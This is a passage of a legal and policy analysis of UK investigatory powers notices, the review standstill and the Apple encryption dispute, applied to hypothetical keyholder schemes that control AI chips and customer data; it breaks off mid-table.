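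The main limit on a national security notice is that its main purpose cannot be to require something that needs a warrant or authorisation. If a subsidiary step needs a warrant, that warrant must also be obtained. The application for a notice must also explain why no other power could achieve the same result. A national security notice cannot be used for ordinary criminal investigations, whereas a technical capability notice can support police warrants for serious crime.

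These limits make it doubtful that the Home Secretary could use section 252 to forbid Scheme B. She might argue that keeping a key does not need a warrant, because only reading somebody's data does. The operator would answer that the only reason to keep the key is to read data later, and that Parliament created technical capability notices for this purpose, with their own restrictions on removing encryption. She would be most tempted to try section 252 where those restrictions ruled out a technical capability notice, and the operator could then say that she was evading them.

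Section 252 may matter more to the keyholders because it has no 10,000-person limit. If a British keyholder body counted as a telecommunications operator, which is arguable, the Home Secretary could order it to approve a job for an intelligence service. The job would still need two more signatures.

The Act treats conduct required by a national security notice as lawful for all purposes. A keyholder or cloud operator that broke a contract to obey a notice would therefore probably have a defence in a British court, but a foreign court might not accept it.

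### The standstill during review

*The Investigatory Powers (Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2018* (2018) let an operator ask for a review of one of the older notices, within the 28-day limit, only if it considers a requirement in the notice unreasonable. The operator does not have to comply with the part it has challenged until the review is over.

Section 18 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added a condition to that relief. While the review continues, the operator must not make any change that would have a "negative effect" on its capability to assist with any warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. Without this condition, an operator could challenge an order to maintain access, then remove the access before the challenge was decided.

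The standstill covers only the services and systems to which the notice relates, so a challenge to a notice about email would not stop a company from changing its AI chips. Within those services, though, the standstill can go further than the notice. If a notice requires only that a cloud company be able to hand over prompts, then during the review the company also could not shorten how long it keeps login records for the same service, because that would reduce its ability to give a different kind of assistance.

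This gives companies a reason not to challenge a notice over a minor point. If they accept the notice, they have to obey its terms, but they avoid a freeze that might block other changes for months.

| Period | Length | When it starts | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 180 days | The day the operator requests the review | The Home Secretary, a Judicial Commissioner and the operator, if all three agree |
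| Decision after the reports | 30 days | The day the Home Secretary has reports from both the Commissioner and the Technical Advisory Board | The Home Secretary alone, in exceptional circumstances, but not past the end of the whole review |

These limits come from the 2025 regulations. The exceptional circumstances in the Code include a terrorist incident and the appointment of a new Home Secretary. The Commissioner can also set deadlines for evidence and disregard anything either side submits late.

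The Home Secretary can't lawfully extend the whole review beyond 180 days unless the operator agrees. But the standstill ends only when she has reviewed the notice, and neither the Act nor the regulations specify what happens if she is late. On a literal reading, the standstill would continue, and the operator might have to ask a court to make her decide.

The Secretary of State can revoke the notice without anyone's approval, but needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to confirm or vary it. The Act sets no separate deadline for that approval. The Home Office expects one judge to approve the original notice, a second to examine it during the review and a third to approve the final decision. According to the Code, the operator does not have to comply with the disputed part until the final decision is approved.

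Routine security patches can continue during a review, but this exception appears only in the Code. The standstill in section 257 has no exception for patches, and the exclusion for bug fixes in the 2025 regulations applies only to notification notices. The Home Secretary would be unlikely to seek an injunction against a patch that her own guidance allows.

### A timeline for Scheme B

Suppose the operator in Scheme B has a notification notice but none of the older notices. It reports on 1 February 2027 that it will lock its customers' data on Monday 1 March. The table shows two versions of what happens next. In both, the Commissioner and the Board finish their reports on day 110 of the review, as in an example in the Home Office's 2024 consultation paper.

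| Step | Notice arrives before launch | Notice arrives after launch |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reports the plan | 1 February | 1 February |
| Officials' time to request more information runs out | 15 February | 15 February |
| A Judicial Commissioner approves a technical capability notice | 25 February | 14 May |
| The Home Secretary gives the notice | 26 February | 17 May |
| Planned launch on 1 March | Does not happen | Goes ahead |
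| The operator asks for a review | 1 March | 7 June |
| The Home Secretary has both reports | 18 June | 24 September |
| Her decision is due | 17 July | 23 October |
| Latest date if she extends the decision period alone | 27 August | 3 December |

If the notice arrives before the launch, the standstill blocks Scheme B for four and a half to six months. If the Home Secretary then revokes the notice, the operator can go ahead. If she confirms it and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves, the operator must maintain its access for two years, or longer if she renews the notice. It could still launch the joint control over jobs, or a version of the encryption for which it keeps a key.

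The Home Office has to draft the notice carefully, because the standstill begins only when the operator asks for a review. Until then, the operator must comply with the notice, but the notice has to allow a reasonable period for each step. If the notice gave the operator six months to provide access, the operator might claim that it could lock the data in the meantime. The Home Secretary could prevent this by requiring the operator to maintain existing access from the first day and allowing longer for any new equipment.

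If the notice arrives after the launch, the operator does not have to comply with the disputed part during the review, and the standstill does not require it to undo a change it has already made. Scheme B could keep running until December, by which time it would have locked nine months of data. But the operator could not move more customers' data behind the lock if the notice covered the service they were using, because that would be a new change with a negative effect.

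### The gap between the report and the notice

The duty to report a change does not put it on hold while the Home Secretary prepares a technical capability notice. After a reasonable time, the operator may launch the change even if officials have told it that a notice is coming. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether she can prepare the notice in time.

Four weeks would be a tight schedule. The Home Secretary has to consult the operator on cost and feasibility, and the Notices Code requires the talks to cover the design of the system the operator would use to give access. She also needs approval before she can give the notice. But the Act sets no minimum length for the consultation, and a Commissioner can give approval orally. Officials would also save time if they had already discussed access with the operator when preparing the notification notice.

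The operator can slow the talks by raising objections that officials need time to answer, and if they cut the talks short, it can complain that the consultation was inadequate. The Home Secretary's best response might be to argue that four weeks was not a reasonable time for so large a change and ask a court to delay the launch. If she succeeded, the reporting duty would have given her the time she needed for the heavier notice. Critics who call the system a veto have this combination of duty and notice in mind.

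### What she can order after launch

A technical capability notice can still apply to a scheme that is already running. Once in effect, it could require the operator to build a way to read new prompts and outputs, for example by adding a key of its own. But the operator could open the data locked since March only with three keyholders' help, so removing that encryption would probably not be reasonably practicable if they refused.

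What the operator could do to make new data readable would depend on who approves the code in the sealed areas. If the operator can change the code alone, a notice could require it to be able to install a version that saves a readable copy of a named customer's prompts. If every change needs approval from three of the five keyholders, the operator can't do that alone, and might have to serve that customer from machines without the lock or stop offering the locked service in its existing form.

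The Home Secretary could also give the operator a retention notice covering records of who used the service and when. Such a notice can require the operator to keep the records in a form it can transmit efficiently in response to requests, so requiring the same five keyholders to unlock them would be hard to justify.

### Scheme A through the same steps

Now suppose the operator plans only Scheme A, with the same launch date of 1 March. It probably has no duty to report the plan, so the Home Secretary may learn of it from the press or not at all.

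She would struggle to justify a technical capability notice, because Scheme A barely affects the operator's ability to help with warrants and requests for communications data. The power to require removal of encryption does not fit either, because a signature check hides no data. At most, she might require the operator to keep enough chips free of the lock for any searching or transcribing it does for investigators.

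A national security notice is the more serious possibility. Computing power could count as a service or facility that helps an intelligence service to work more effectively. The Home Secretary might order the operator to keep 500 of its 20,000 chips available for an agency to use without the keyholders' approval. Running a model does not in itself need a warrant, but the agency would need lawful authority for any private data it used. The Home Secretary could in principle order the operator not to install the lock at all, but she would have to explain why a reserved pool of chips was not enough.

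If the operator asked for a review of that notice, the standstill might stop Scheme A even though the scheme protects no data. The standstill bans changes that would harm the operator's ability to assist in relation to "any" notice under the 2016 Act, which includes the national security notice itself. That notice would demand computing power, and the lock would harm the operator's ability to provide it. The operator could object that it does not have to comply with the notice during the review, so the lock takes away nothing it currently has to provide. But the standstill protects assistance that the operator "may be required" to give, which seems to include what the notice would demand if confirmed. On that reading, if the notice were given on 26 February and the operator requested a review on 1 March, Scheme A could be on hold until 27 August.

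If a notice arrived after the launch, the lock would stay in place during any review. Whether the operator could comply afterwards would depend on where the lock is. If it is in the software that assigns jobs to machines, the operator's engineers could exempt 500 chips in an afternoon. If it is built into the chips and the keyholders must approve any update, the operator might have to buy other chips for the agency. The Home Secretary would have to consider this difficulty, because she must consider technical feasibility before giving either kind of notice.

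The operator could not tell the keyholders about the reserved chips without her permission. The keyholders would keep voting on the jobs submitted to them, and might never learn that 500 chips could run without their approval unless they could independently check every chip in the data centre.

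## Apple's encrypted backups and the British order

Only one technical capability notice has become officially public, and it went to Apple. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, which stores Apple customers' backups, photos and files. Apple launched the setting in the US in December 2022 and in Britain a month later, two years before the Home Secretary reportedly gave the notice in January 2025.

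### Why Apple cannot read the data

iCloud encrypts customers' files by default, but Apple keeps the keys in its own data centres. If the police bring a warrant for a suspect's backup, Apple can decrypt it and hand it over. When a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most of the data stay only on devices the customer trusts, such as a phone and a laptop, so Apple can't do that.

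Apple also can't restore access for a customer who gets locked out. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the community news site anoni.net, customers must name a recovery contact or create a recovery key before they turn the setting on. Apple keeps the keys for iCloud Mail, Contacts and Calendars whether or not the setting is on, so it can still hand over a suspect's iCloud emails under a warrant.

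An Apple customer's keys open only that customer's data, and investigators can still seize the phone or demand the passcode. In Scheme B, however, three keyholders together could open every customer's data, and customers might have no key of their own to hand over.

### From the first order to the second

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Home Secretary reportedly gives Apple a technical capability notice |
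| 7 February 2025 | The Washington Post reports the notice |
| Later in February 2025 | Apple stops new British users from turning on Advanced Data Protection |
| 7 April 2025 | The Tribunal refuses to keep the existence of Apple's legal claim secret |
| 19 August 2025 | The US Director of National Intelligence announces that Britain has dropped its demand |
| September 2025 | The Home Secretary reportedly gives Apple a second notice |
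| Autumn 2025 | The Tribunal dismisses Apple's first claim because circumstances have changed |
| July 2026 | Apple brings a second claim |
| 19 November 2026 | The Tribunal confirms that Apple has received a notice |

*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) records a Washington Post report that the first notice demanded a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. The Home Office stressed that investigators would still need a warrant for any individual's data (The Star, *Apple appealing against UK 'back door' order, tribunal confirms*, 2025).

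The first notice may have applied to iCloud users worldwide and to data outside Advanced Data Protection, according to court documents described in Briefly's *Home Office back door seeks world wide access to Apple iCloud*, a digest of a Computer Weekly story. Those documents may not match the real notice. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* reports that in July 2025 the Tribunal had told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple. These are treated as true so that judges can decide points of law without the government having to admit what it has done.

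Apple never confirmed why it withdrew the setting, and The Record pointed out that the law would forbid Apple to say so if a notice were the reason. The timing leaves little doubt that one was. Commentators disagree about whether the withdrawal counted as compliance. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that Apple withdrew the setting "rather than comply", while Martin thought Apple had effectively complied.

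Apple still has the keys of British customers who never turned on the encryption setting, so it can answer warrants for their data. Withdrawing the setting in Britain did not give Apple the keys of British customers who were already using it, or of users abroad, whom the first notice reportedly covered. Apple said it would give the existing British users time to turn the setting off themselves, but it had not set a deadline by 19 November 2026.

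### American pressure and the data access agreement

The American government objected within weeks. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that forcing a company to create a "backdoor" into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump compared the British demand to something "you hear about with China". Vice President Vance complained in front of reporters that British policies were affecting American technology companies, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer replied that Britain did not want to reach across to US citizens.

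In July, the Financial Times quoted an official in Britain's technology department who expected that the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into American citizens' data. Six weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the Home Secretary had issued a new order in September. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order.

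The second notice reportedly covers only British users. Keenan and Basri infer that the government either withdrew and reissued the notice or substantially modified it under American pressure. If so, the pressure removed Americans' data from the order but did not help British customers. Privacy International argues in *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order* that the effect is still global. This claim is reasonable if Apple would have to build a way into the encryption, because the same software runs on devices around the world and other governments could ask for the same access.

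The US had a say partly because of its data access agreement with the UK, which took effect in October 2022. American law generally forbids American companies to give the contents of customers' accounts directly to a foreign government. The agreement lifted that ban for investigations of serious crime. British authorities could send an order straight to an American company instead of asking the US Justice Department to obtain the data, but they could not use the agreement to target Americans or anyone in the US.

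The CLOUD Act, the 2018 American statute behind the agreement, also provides that such agreements cannot require companies to be able to decrypt data. A British order for a backup protected by Advanced Data Protection would therefore produce a file that Apple could not open. Britain needed a power of its own to get readable data, and the technical capability notice provided it.

Ministers could have argued that a worldwide ability to decrypt did not breach the agreement so long as no warrant named an American. In her letter, Gabbard treated the ability itself as the violation. Either government can end the agreement, but Britain had more to lose because so many of the companies that store British suspects' data are American. That gave the US leverage even if nobody mentioned it in the talks.

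### Why the secrecy argument failed

In early 2025 the Home Secretary asked that the March hearing on Apple's claim not be publicly listed. Singh and Johnson refused, calling that "a truly extraordinary step". In April they also rejected her argument that publishing the parties' names and the subject of the case would harm national security. They gave their full reasons only in a private judgment.

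By the next hearing, on 17 September 2026, the parties were arguing about whether the government could be made to confirm that the notice existed. The Tribunal's rules bar it from disclosing anything that would damage national security, however strong the public interest in disclosure, so the judges had to decide whether confirmation would cause any damage.

Courts normally accept a minister's assessment of such a risk unless it is irrational or legally flawed. But how much deference they owe it depends on their confidence in how officials prepared it, and the Home Secretary offered little evidence. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), her witness evidence was that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice. The Home Office said it had investigated the newspaper stories and identified no government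 source, but it gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm.

The judges did not accept that account. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to The Times and the Financial Times. The government had also let Apple brief senior American officials. The judges noted that anyone could find out about the order by asking Google's chatbot, and concluded that officially confirming it would tell hostile actors nothing significant that they didn't already know. The decision's citation is [2026] UKIPTrib 9.

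The content of the notice remains secret. The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, though publishing some details might not. They will decide what to release once the parties have exchanged evidence.

The result depended heavily on the leaks. If nobody had briefed the newspapers, the Home Secretary would have had a much stronger argument that confirmation would reveal something new. A British cloud company whose notice had not leaked could not count on the same outcome.

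Outsiders would probably get no further with a freedom of information request. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner upheld the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny that it held information about the Apple notice, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The Commissioner relied on an exemption for information connected with the security services. Unlike the Tribunal's rule, this exemption does not require the government to show that disclosure would do harm.

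### The government's response and the 2027 hearing

After the November ruling, a government spokesperson told The Record that Apple had been helping investigators for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges should make decisions about public safety, rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". Braverman had made a similar argument in 2023.

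The word "maintain" suggests that officials measure Apple's duty by what it could do before customers took over the keys. For an account that already uses Advanced Data Protection, Apple could meet that standard only by getting the keys back. The Home Office could apply the same standard to the operator in Scheme B, which can read its customers' prompts today.

The Tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It had listed the claim by Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals for December 2026, but all the parties agreed that this date was impractical. They told the judges they could probably agree on a timetable leading to a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Keenan and Basri, writing a week after the ruling, expected the Tribunal to hold crucial parts of that hearing in private.

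Apple has five grounds of challenge, and according to Stanciuc the Tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. One of those two is whether the power extends to interception outside the UK. That question matters more to a foreign cloud company than to the operator in Scheme B, whose chips are in Britain.

The other question is whether the government can use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on that ground, the Home Secretary would find it hard to order the operator in Scheme B to keep a master key, although she could presumably still require help with data the operator can read. A loss for Apple would give her a much firmer basis for insisting on the key. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. A ruling on that ground might depend on the facts of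 Apple's notice and settle less for other companies.

The hearing may never deal with Apple's notice. The government can withdraw a notice or settle a claim rather than defend the notice in court, and Apple's first claim ended after the government reportedly replaced the first notice. The campaigners' claim continued after that change because they are challenging the system of notices in general.

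### An order that came after the launch

Apple launched Advanced Data Protection before the notification power existed. It may have warned officials anyway, perhaps under the older reporting duty, but nothing public shows that it did. The case is therefore evidence that the government can act against encryption already in use, but it does not show how ministers would use an early warning.

The case helps to explain why the government wanted a prior notification duty. British customers who turned on Advanced Data Protection before February 2025 could still be using it 21 months later. Apple can't decrypt their backups and is relying on them to turn the setting off. If the first notice had arrived before the feature launched, and Apple had responded in the same way, no British customer would have been able to turn it on.

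Data locked under Scheme B would present the same difficulty, so the Home Secretary would have a strong reason to act before the launch. She could cite Apple's remaining users as an example to a Judicial Commissioner.

The second notice also came after the standstill during review had become law. If the notice covers iCloud backups and Apple asked for a review, Apple could not have offered the setting to new British users again until the review ended. It is not publicly known whether Apple asked for one.

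### Withdrawing a product when the chips are in Britain

Apple could withdraw the setting without moving any equipment. It kept selling phones and storage in Britain, and could still say, as it did on its British support page in September 2025, that it had never built a back door into its products. Its British customers lost the option of stronger protection.

The operator in Scheme B could copy part of this. If a notice covered only British customers, it could stop offering them locked storage and keep offering it to everyone else. Prompts and outputs are easy to separate because each belongs to a particular customer. Model weights are harder to separate because one set may serve customers in 50 countries, so a readable copy kept for British purposes would contain the whole model.

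A customer who cared about the data lock could leave quickly. Sending two terabytes of model weights abroad would take about half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator could not move as fast, because its chips need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity, and finding those in another country could take years. Its threat to leave Britain would be most effective before it built the data centre. Afterwards, it would probably have to run the chips without the lock or sell them.

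Withdrawal would also damage a shared-key scheme more than it damaged Apple's product. A customer in France loses no protection when Apple withdraws a setting in Britain. But if several countries had agreed to joint control so that each could be confident about what the others' chips were running, one large British data centre without the start lock would weaken that confidence for all of them. The Home Secretary could draw little support from the Apple dispute for removing a start lock, because that dispute concerns readable data.

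If the lock is built into the chips, as in Scheme C, a data centre that withdraws from the scheme may be unable to keep working. A keyholder body that objected to a British order could refuse to approve any more large jobs, and the data centre could then use its chips only for small ones. This would give the keyholders bargaining power that Apple's customers lacked, because those customers had no way to make iCloud stop. It would also give the government a reason to intervene before the chips were installed.

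The US government supported Apple, at least until the order stopped covering Americans. An American chip designer might get similar support if Britain tried to dictate the design of chips sold worldwide. A British cloud company with mainly British customers probably would not get it, even if three of its keyholders were abroad.

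## Whether advance notice amounts to a veto

Apple's public dispute with the Home Office concerned a feature that customers were already using. The company had also objected, in the summer of 2023, to a duty to report changes before release, telling the Home Office that it would let ministers "summarily and secretly veto" new security technology. Ministers have always replied that the duty gives them no power to stop anything. Both could be right, because Apple was describing the combined effect of several powers and ministers were describing the duty alone.

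### The argument in five steps

The critics' case depends on five claims:

1. A company under a notification notice has to tell the Home Secretary about a new security feature before launching it.
2. The Home Secretary can then give the company a technical capability notice before the launch date.
3. That notice can lawfully require the company to keep the access that the feature would remove.
4. If the company asks for a review, the standstill prevents it from launching the feature in the meantime.
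5. The company may not tell anyone about either notice.

If all five are true, the government can hold back a security feature, and the public may never learn that anyone designed it.

techUK gave MPs the fullest version in March 2024. It accepted that a notification notice cannot itself block a product, but argued that the powers together would let the government veto changes or delay them indefinitely. CCIA's *Investigatory Powers Act (Amendment) Bill Call for Evidence* called the result a "de facto veto on product development". Open Rights Group objected, in *ORG's Submission to the House of Commons Public Bill Committee*, that Britain could stop secure services from launching without clear independent oversight.

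The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, was more cautious. ITI's *Written evidence submitted by the Information Technology Industry Council* (2024) described significant delay but did not use the word "veto". It added that the powers could distort competition, because a company under notices might have to hold back an update while a rival without them launched its own. *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (2024), by the Internet Society and the digital rights group Access Now, concentrated on end-to-end encryption. It argued that the Bill would let ministers prevent companies from introducing such encryption, or make them build in weaknesses that would expose messages. It also warned that attackers could exploit a security flaw while a company waited to fix it.

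### Complaints that the final law answered

Some of these objections were to the 2023 proposal or an early version of the Bill, and no longer apply. The 2025 regulations exclude bug fixes, which deals with most of the concern about patches, at least for notification notices.

Privacy International feared in 2023 that companies would have to stop changing their products during open-ended talks, before any judge had approved a notice. The Home Office replied that a review can begin only after three steps, which the Act also puts in this order: the Home Secretary consults the company, a Judicial Commissioner approves the notice, and the company receives it.

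A judge approves the notice before the standstill begins, so Apple was wrong to call the standstill an "extra-judicial" injunction. A narrower complaint is valid, because the judge does not have to hear from the company at that stage and the Technical Advisory Board has not yet considered whether the notice is workable or what it would cost. A company might therefore hold back a product for months because of a notice that the Board eventually criticises.

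The Internet Society also said that the government had refused to set a time limit for reviews, and that the Home Secretary could therefore keep an insecure system in place by doing nothing. At that time, the Bill already required regulations to set a limit, which is now 180 days. techUK had also asked for 180 days, but wanted Parliament to write the figure into the Act.

### What ministers told Parliament

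A minister told MPs in February 2024 that the notice "merely enables a conversation to begin", according to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [Lords] Debate* (2024). Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, told the committee examining the Bill on 7 March that nothing in the notification process would let the Home Secretary "delay, prevent or alter" a company's plans, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2024). The Notices Code now sets out the same position.

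Stuart McDonald, speaking for the Scottish National Party, answered that the critics were worried about the combination of powers. Tugendhat replied that many of the powers had existed for a long time and that he had not seen them produce this effect. This was a poor answer, because the standstill and the notification notice were both new and nobody had yet used them together.

Labour supported the Bill but relayed the industry's concerns. In the same committee, Dan Jarvis asked how ministers would respond to operators who thought the new system could "hinder and even veto product development" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2024)). Fifteen months later, as security minister, he took the regulations that completed the system through the Commons.

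On 25 March, McDonald tried to amend the Bill to remove the standstill and the notification notice or, failing that, to require a Judicial Commissioner to approve each notification notice. Jeremy Wright, a Conservative former Attorney General, wanted to keep both powers but limit them to material changes, prevent indefinite holds on products, and let companies appeal. The debate is in UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [Lords]* (2024).

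MPs never voted on McDonald's amendments about notices. They rejected another of his amendments, on bulk personal data, by 257 votes to 39, and then the time for debate ran out. According to UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Amendment Bill to undergo further Lords scrutiny*, the Lords had held only one vote at the equivalent stage, also about personal data. The Commons changed the clause on notification notices, but a minister described the changes to peers as "minor and technical" in Hansard's *Commons Amendments* (2024).

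Wright got part of what he wanted through the later regulations. Notification notices now cover only changes with a material effect, and reviews have a time limit. But the standstill still applies to any change with a negative effect, however small. A company can challenge a heavier notice through a review or in the Tribunal, but it normally has to keep the government's access in place while it does so.

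McDonald's proposal to have a judge approve notification notices would have mattered less to the veto argument than the attention it received suggests. The judge would have decided whether a company should have to report its plans, and any order to change those plans already needs a judge's approval. The Home Office thought this extra approval unnecessary because it considered reporting a small burden that does not intrude further on anyone's privacy. techUK disagreed, arguing that having to disclose business plans to a government is itself a serious restriction on a company.

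techUK also drafted a clause that would have gone further. Each notification notice would have expired after 14 days unless the Home Secretary renewed it. She could not then have given a company one notice and waited years for it to report something.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

Only companies with a notification notice have to give the warning, and the Home Office expects few companies to receive one. This limits the critics' claim only partly, because the Home Secretary chooses the companies and has good reason to choose those whose data investigators use most. An AI cloud operator that investigators rarely contact might escape the duty, but a market leader probably would not.

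Timing is a bigger weakness in the argument. In evidence that McDonald read to the Commons, Apple said that the Home Secretary could "immediately seek" a technical capability notice once she heard of a new feature. She would still have to consult the company and persuade a Commissioner before issuing one, and the company could launch the feature once a reasonable time had passed.

The history of Advanced Data Protection also suggests that the government does not always act quickly when it knows about a change early. The Home Office had a month's public warning of the British launch, because the feature was already available in the US, but the first notice reportedly came two years later. Officials may have been negotiating in the meantime, or ministers may have been reluctant to confront Apple, so this is only one uncertain example.

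The critics could reply that officials can draft most of a technical capability notice before a company reports anything, and then need to add only the details of the new feature.

A company cannot easily prevent an order by refusing to talk. The Home Office has said companies should be free not to take part in consultations, but a duty to consult normally requires only that the company get a fair chance to respond. Silence might even speed up the process, and the company would lose the chance to explain why the order was impractical.

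### The choice after a notice arrives

A company that receives a technical capability notice before its launch must preserve the government's access even if it objects, because asking for a review triggers the standstill.

In the March debate, Wright suggested to Tugendhat that a company would in practice have to stop developing the product. Tugendhat answered "Not necessarily" and said he could explain why only in a more secure setting. A simple explanation may be that the standstill prohibits changes to the services a notice covers, so engineers could presumably go on building and testing a feature that no customer can use yet. That would not help a company that had promised customers the feature by a certain date.

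In a letter to the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Fox, Lord Sharpe, the Home Office minister in the Lords, was clearer about what the government wanted. Sharpe (2024), in *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, wrote that companies could launch new technologies during a review "so long as lawful access is built into them". Fox had wanted to limit the standstill's effect outside the UK, and Sharpe's assurance covered launches in other countries on the same condition.

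For most products this condition is not a veto, because a company can add video calls or a faster database and still answer warrants. But customer-held encryption keys are meant to deny the provider access, so requiring continued access rules them out. The same is true of Scheme B. Tugendhat could describe this outcome as leaving the operator free to launch any product that kept its access to customers' data, while Apple could describe it as his veto of the only product the operator wanted to launch.

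"Veto" is still misleading in one respect, because the Home Secretary needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval to impose the condition. That approval is a real check, even if the Commissioner has heard only the government's account of the technology.

The claim that a notice can lawfully cover the change is also unsettled for Scheme B, because Apple's current case may decide whether the government can use the power to control the security a company offers. For Scheme A the claim fails, and the Home Secretary would have to rely on a national security notice. The companies hardly discussed that kind of notice in their evidence on the veto, because they were worried about encryption.

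### What outsiders would see

The public could see that Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection, because British customers could no longer turn it on. If an order had stopped the feature before Apple announced it, customers would not have known about it. A prior notification duty therefore makes it easier for a government to act unnoticed, even with the same kind of order and the same judge approving it.

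techUK raised a related problem for companies that operate in several countries. A British order might cause a company to break another country's law, and the company could not mention the order in its defence. McDonald asked how anyone could resolve such a conflict if the company had to keep it secret. Tugendhat said that the practice was long-standing and worked, but gave no details. The Home Secretary can allow a company to tell a foreign court or government, as she reportedly did for Apple, but the company has no right to insist.

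A shared-key scheme would be harder to hold back quietly. The five keyholders would have discussed the design, signed contracts and prepared their equipment, so they would know if the launch did not happen. They might not know why, but they could publicly ask the operator and the Home Office. If the operator dropped the plan before approaching any keyholders, they would not know it had existed.

### Whether companies would avoid designs they must report

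A company might give up a design without receiving any order. Apple warned that companies would stop investing in security technologies that ministers might veto. CCIA predicted that product development would shift from what British customers wanted towards the government's demands for access, and that some services could leave the country. A group of British and North American academics told MPs that the duty would slow security updates.

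Writing a report costs little compared with developing a new encryption system. The risk of an order afterwards, rather than the report itself, would deter a company, and that risk is much greater for some companies than for others.

Suppose a data lock costs £10 million to develop and would bring in £15 million, but the operator thinks there is a 40% chance that an order will stop it from launching in Britain. If all the operator's customers are British, its expected revenue is £9 million, which is less than the development cost, so the project is not worth starting. For a global company with 4% of its sales in Britain, expected revenue would fall by only about £240,000, so it would go ahead, perhaps leaving Britain out. But if the order could stop the launch worldwide, as Apple feared, the global company would face the same calculation as the British one.

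Early reporting can reduce the financial risk, because an operator that learns at the design stage that officials will object can stop before it has spent most of the £10 million. But a project can then end after one meeting, without any order for a judge to examine.

No public evidence shows that a company has abandoned a design because of section 258A. The predictions came before the section was in force, from organisations trying to change it. CCIA also published polling in which half of respondents said privacy, limited data collection and end-to-end encryption were important in choosing a messaging service. That may show what British customers would lose, but it does not show how companies will behave.

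One prediction in Apple's 2023 submission came true. It said that the existing powers could force Apple to withdraw security features publicly from the British market, and about a year and a half later Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection. This supports the view that technical capability notices lead companies to withdraw some features from Britain. It is weaker evidence about notification notices, because Apple had already launched the feature and was not reacting to a duty to report it.

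The government's claim that notices have had no demonstrable effect on innovation is no better supported. Researchers could check whether the gap between British and foreign launch dates for security features has grown since June 2025, but they would not know which companies had notices, and companies also delay British launches for other reasons, including different regulations. The deterrent effect is plausible for a mainly British cloud operator, but it has not yet been shown for any company.

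### Podchasov and the limits set by human rights law

In February 2024, while the Bill was before the Commons, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Podchasov v Russia*. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information that would help decrypt the messages of six suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not do this without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, brought the case to the court.

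The Court found that Russia had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. It held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken security for all their users. The Court also objected that Russian law required companies to store everyone's communications and gave the security services direct access to them without adequate safeguards.

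Apple cited the ruling in its evidence to MPs. The Internet Society argued that the ruling's principles would apply whenever a government asked a service to break or weaken end-to-end encryption.

The judgment binds only Russia, which had already left the Council of Europe, but the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to take the Strasbourg court's decisions into account. The Act also requires ministers and Judicial Commissioners to respect Convention rights, unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice. The technical capability power does leave a choice, because the Home Secretary decides whether to use it and what to demand. A company could therefore rely on *Podchasov* to argue that a particular notice was disproportionate, without having to show that the whole power was unlawful.

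Government lawyers would point to the differences. In Britain, a judge approves the notice, and investigators need a separate warrant before they read anyone's data. An order given before launch would also leave existing security as it was. The operator in Scheme B can already read its customers' prompts, so an order to keep that ability would prevent an improvement without removing a protection customers already had. Advance notice may therefore help the government in a human rights case as well as giving it more time.

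The customers would answer that a master key exposes all of them, including those whom no investigator suspects of anything. They could cite an older case that Britain lost, *S and Marper* (2008). As Privacy International pointed out in its 2023 submission, the Strasbourg court objected in that case to the "blanket and indiscriminate" way the police kept the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. A Commissioner might be more willing to approve an order that required the operator to leave encryption off only for customers named in warrants.

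*Podchasov* therefore gives Scheme B's operator a serious argument but does not guarantee success. If the operator persuaded a court that the power itself breached the Convention, a higher court could declare the two incompatible, but the power would remain in force until Parliament changed it.

The case would barely help Scheme A. Removing a start lock does not expose anyone's messages, so Article 8 hardly applies. The operator could argue that an order interfered with its property, but the Convention gives governments much more freedom to control how people use their property than to read their messages.

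### A government that wants the chips for itself

Suppose a future government wants to be the only user of a cluster of 20,000 AI chips. It learns through a notification notice that the cluster's operator will introduce Scheme A in four weeks. The operator probably doesn't have to report this change, but assume it did so out of caution. After the launch, the keyholders could refuse to approve large jobs for the government.

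The table shows what the government could do under the 2016 Act.

| What the government wants to do | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Extend the notification notice to more of the operator's systems | The Home Secretary alone, after consulting the operator |
| Stop the operator from telling the keyholders about the notice | The Home Secretary alone |
| Persuade the operator to delay or abandon the lock | The operator |
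| Delay the launch because the operator reported it too late | A court |
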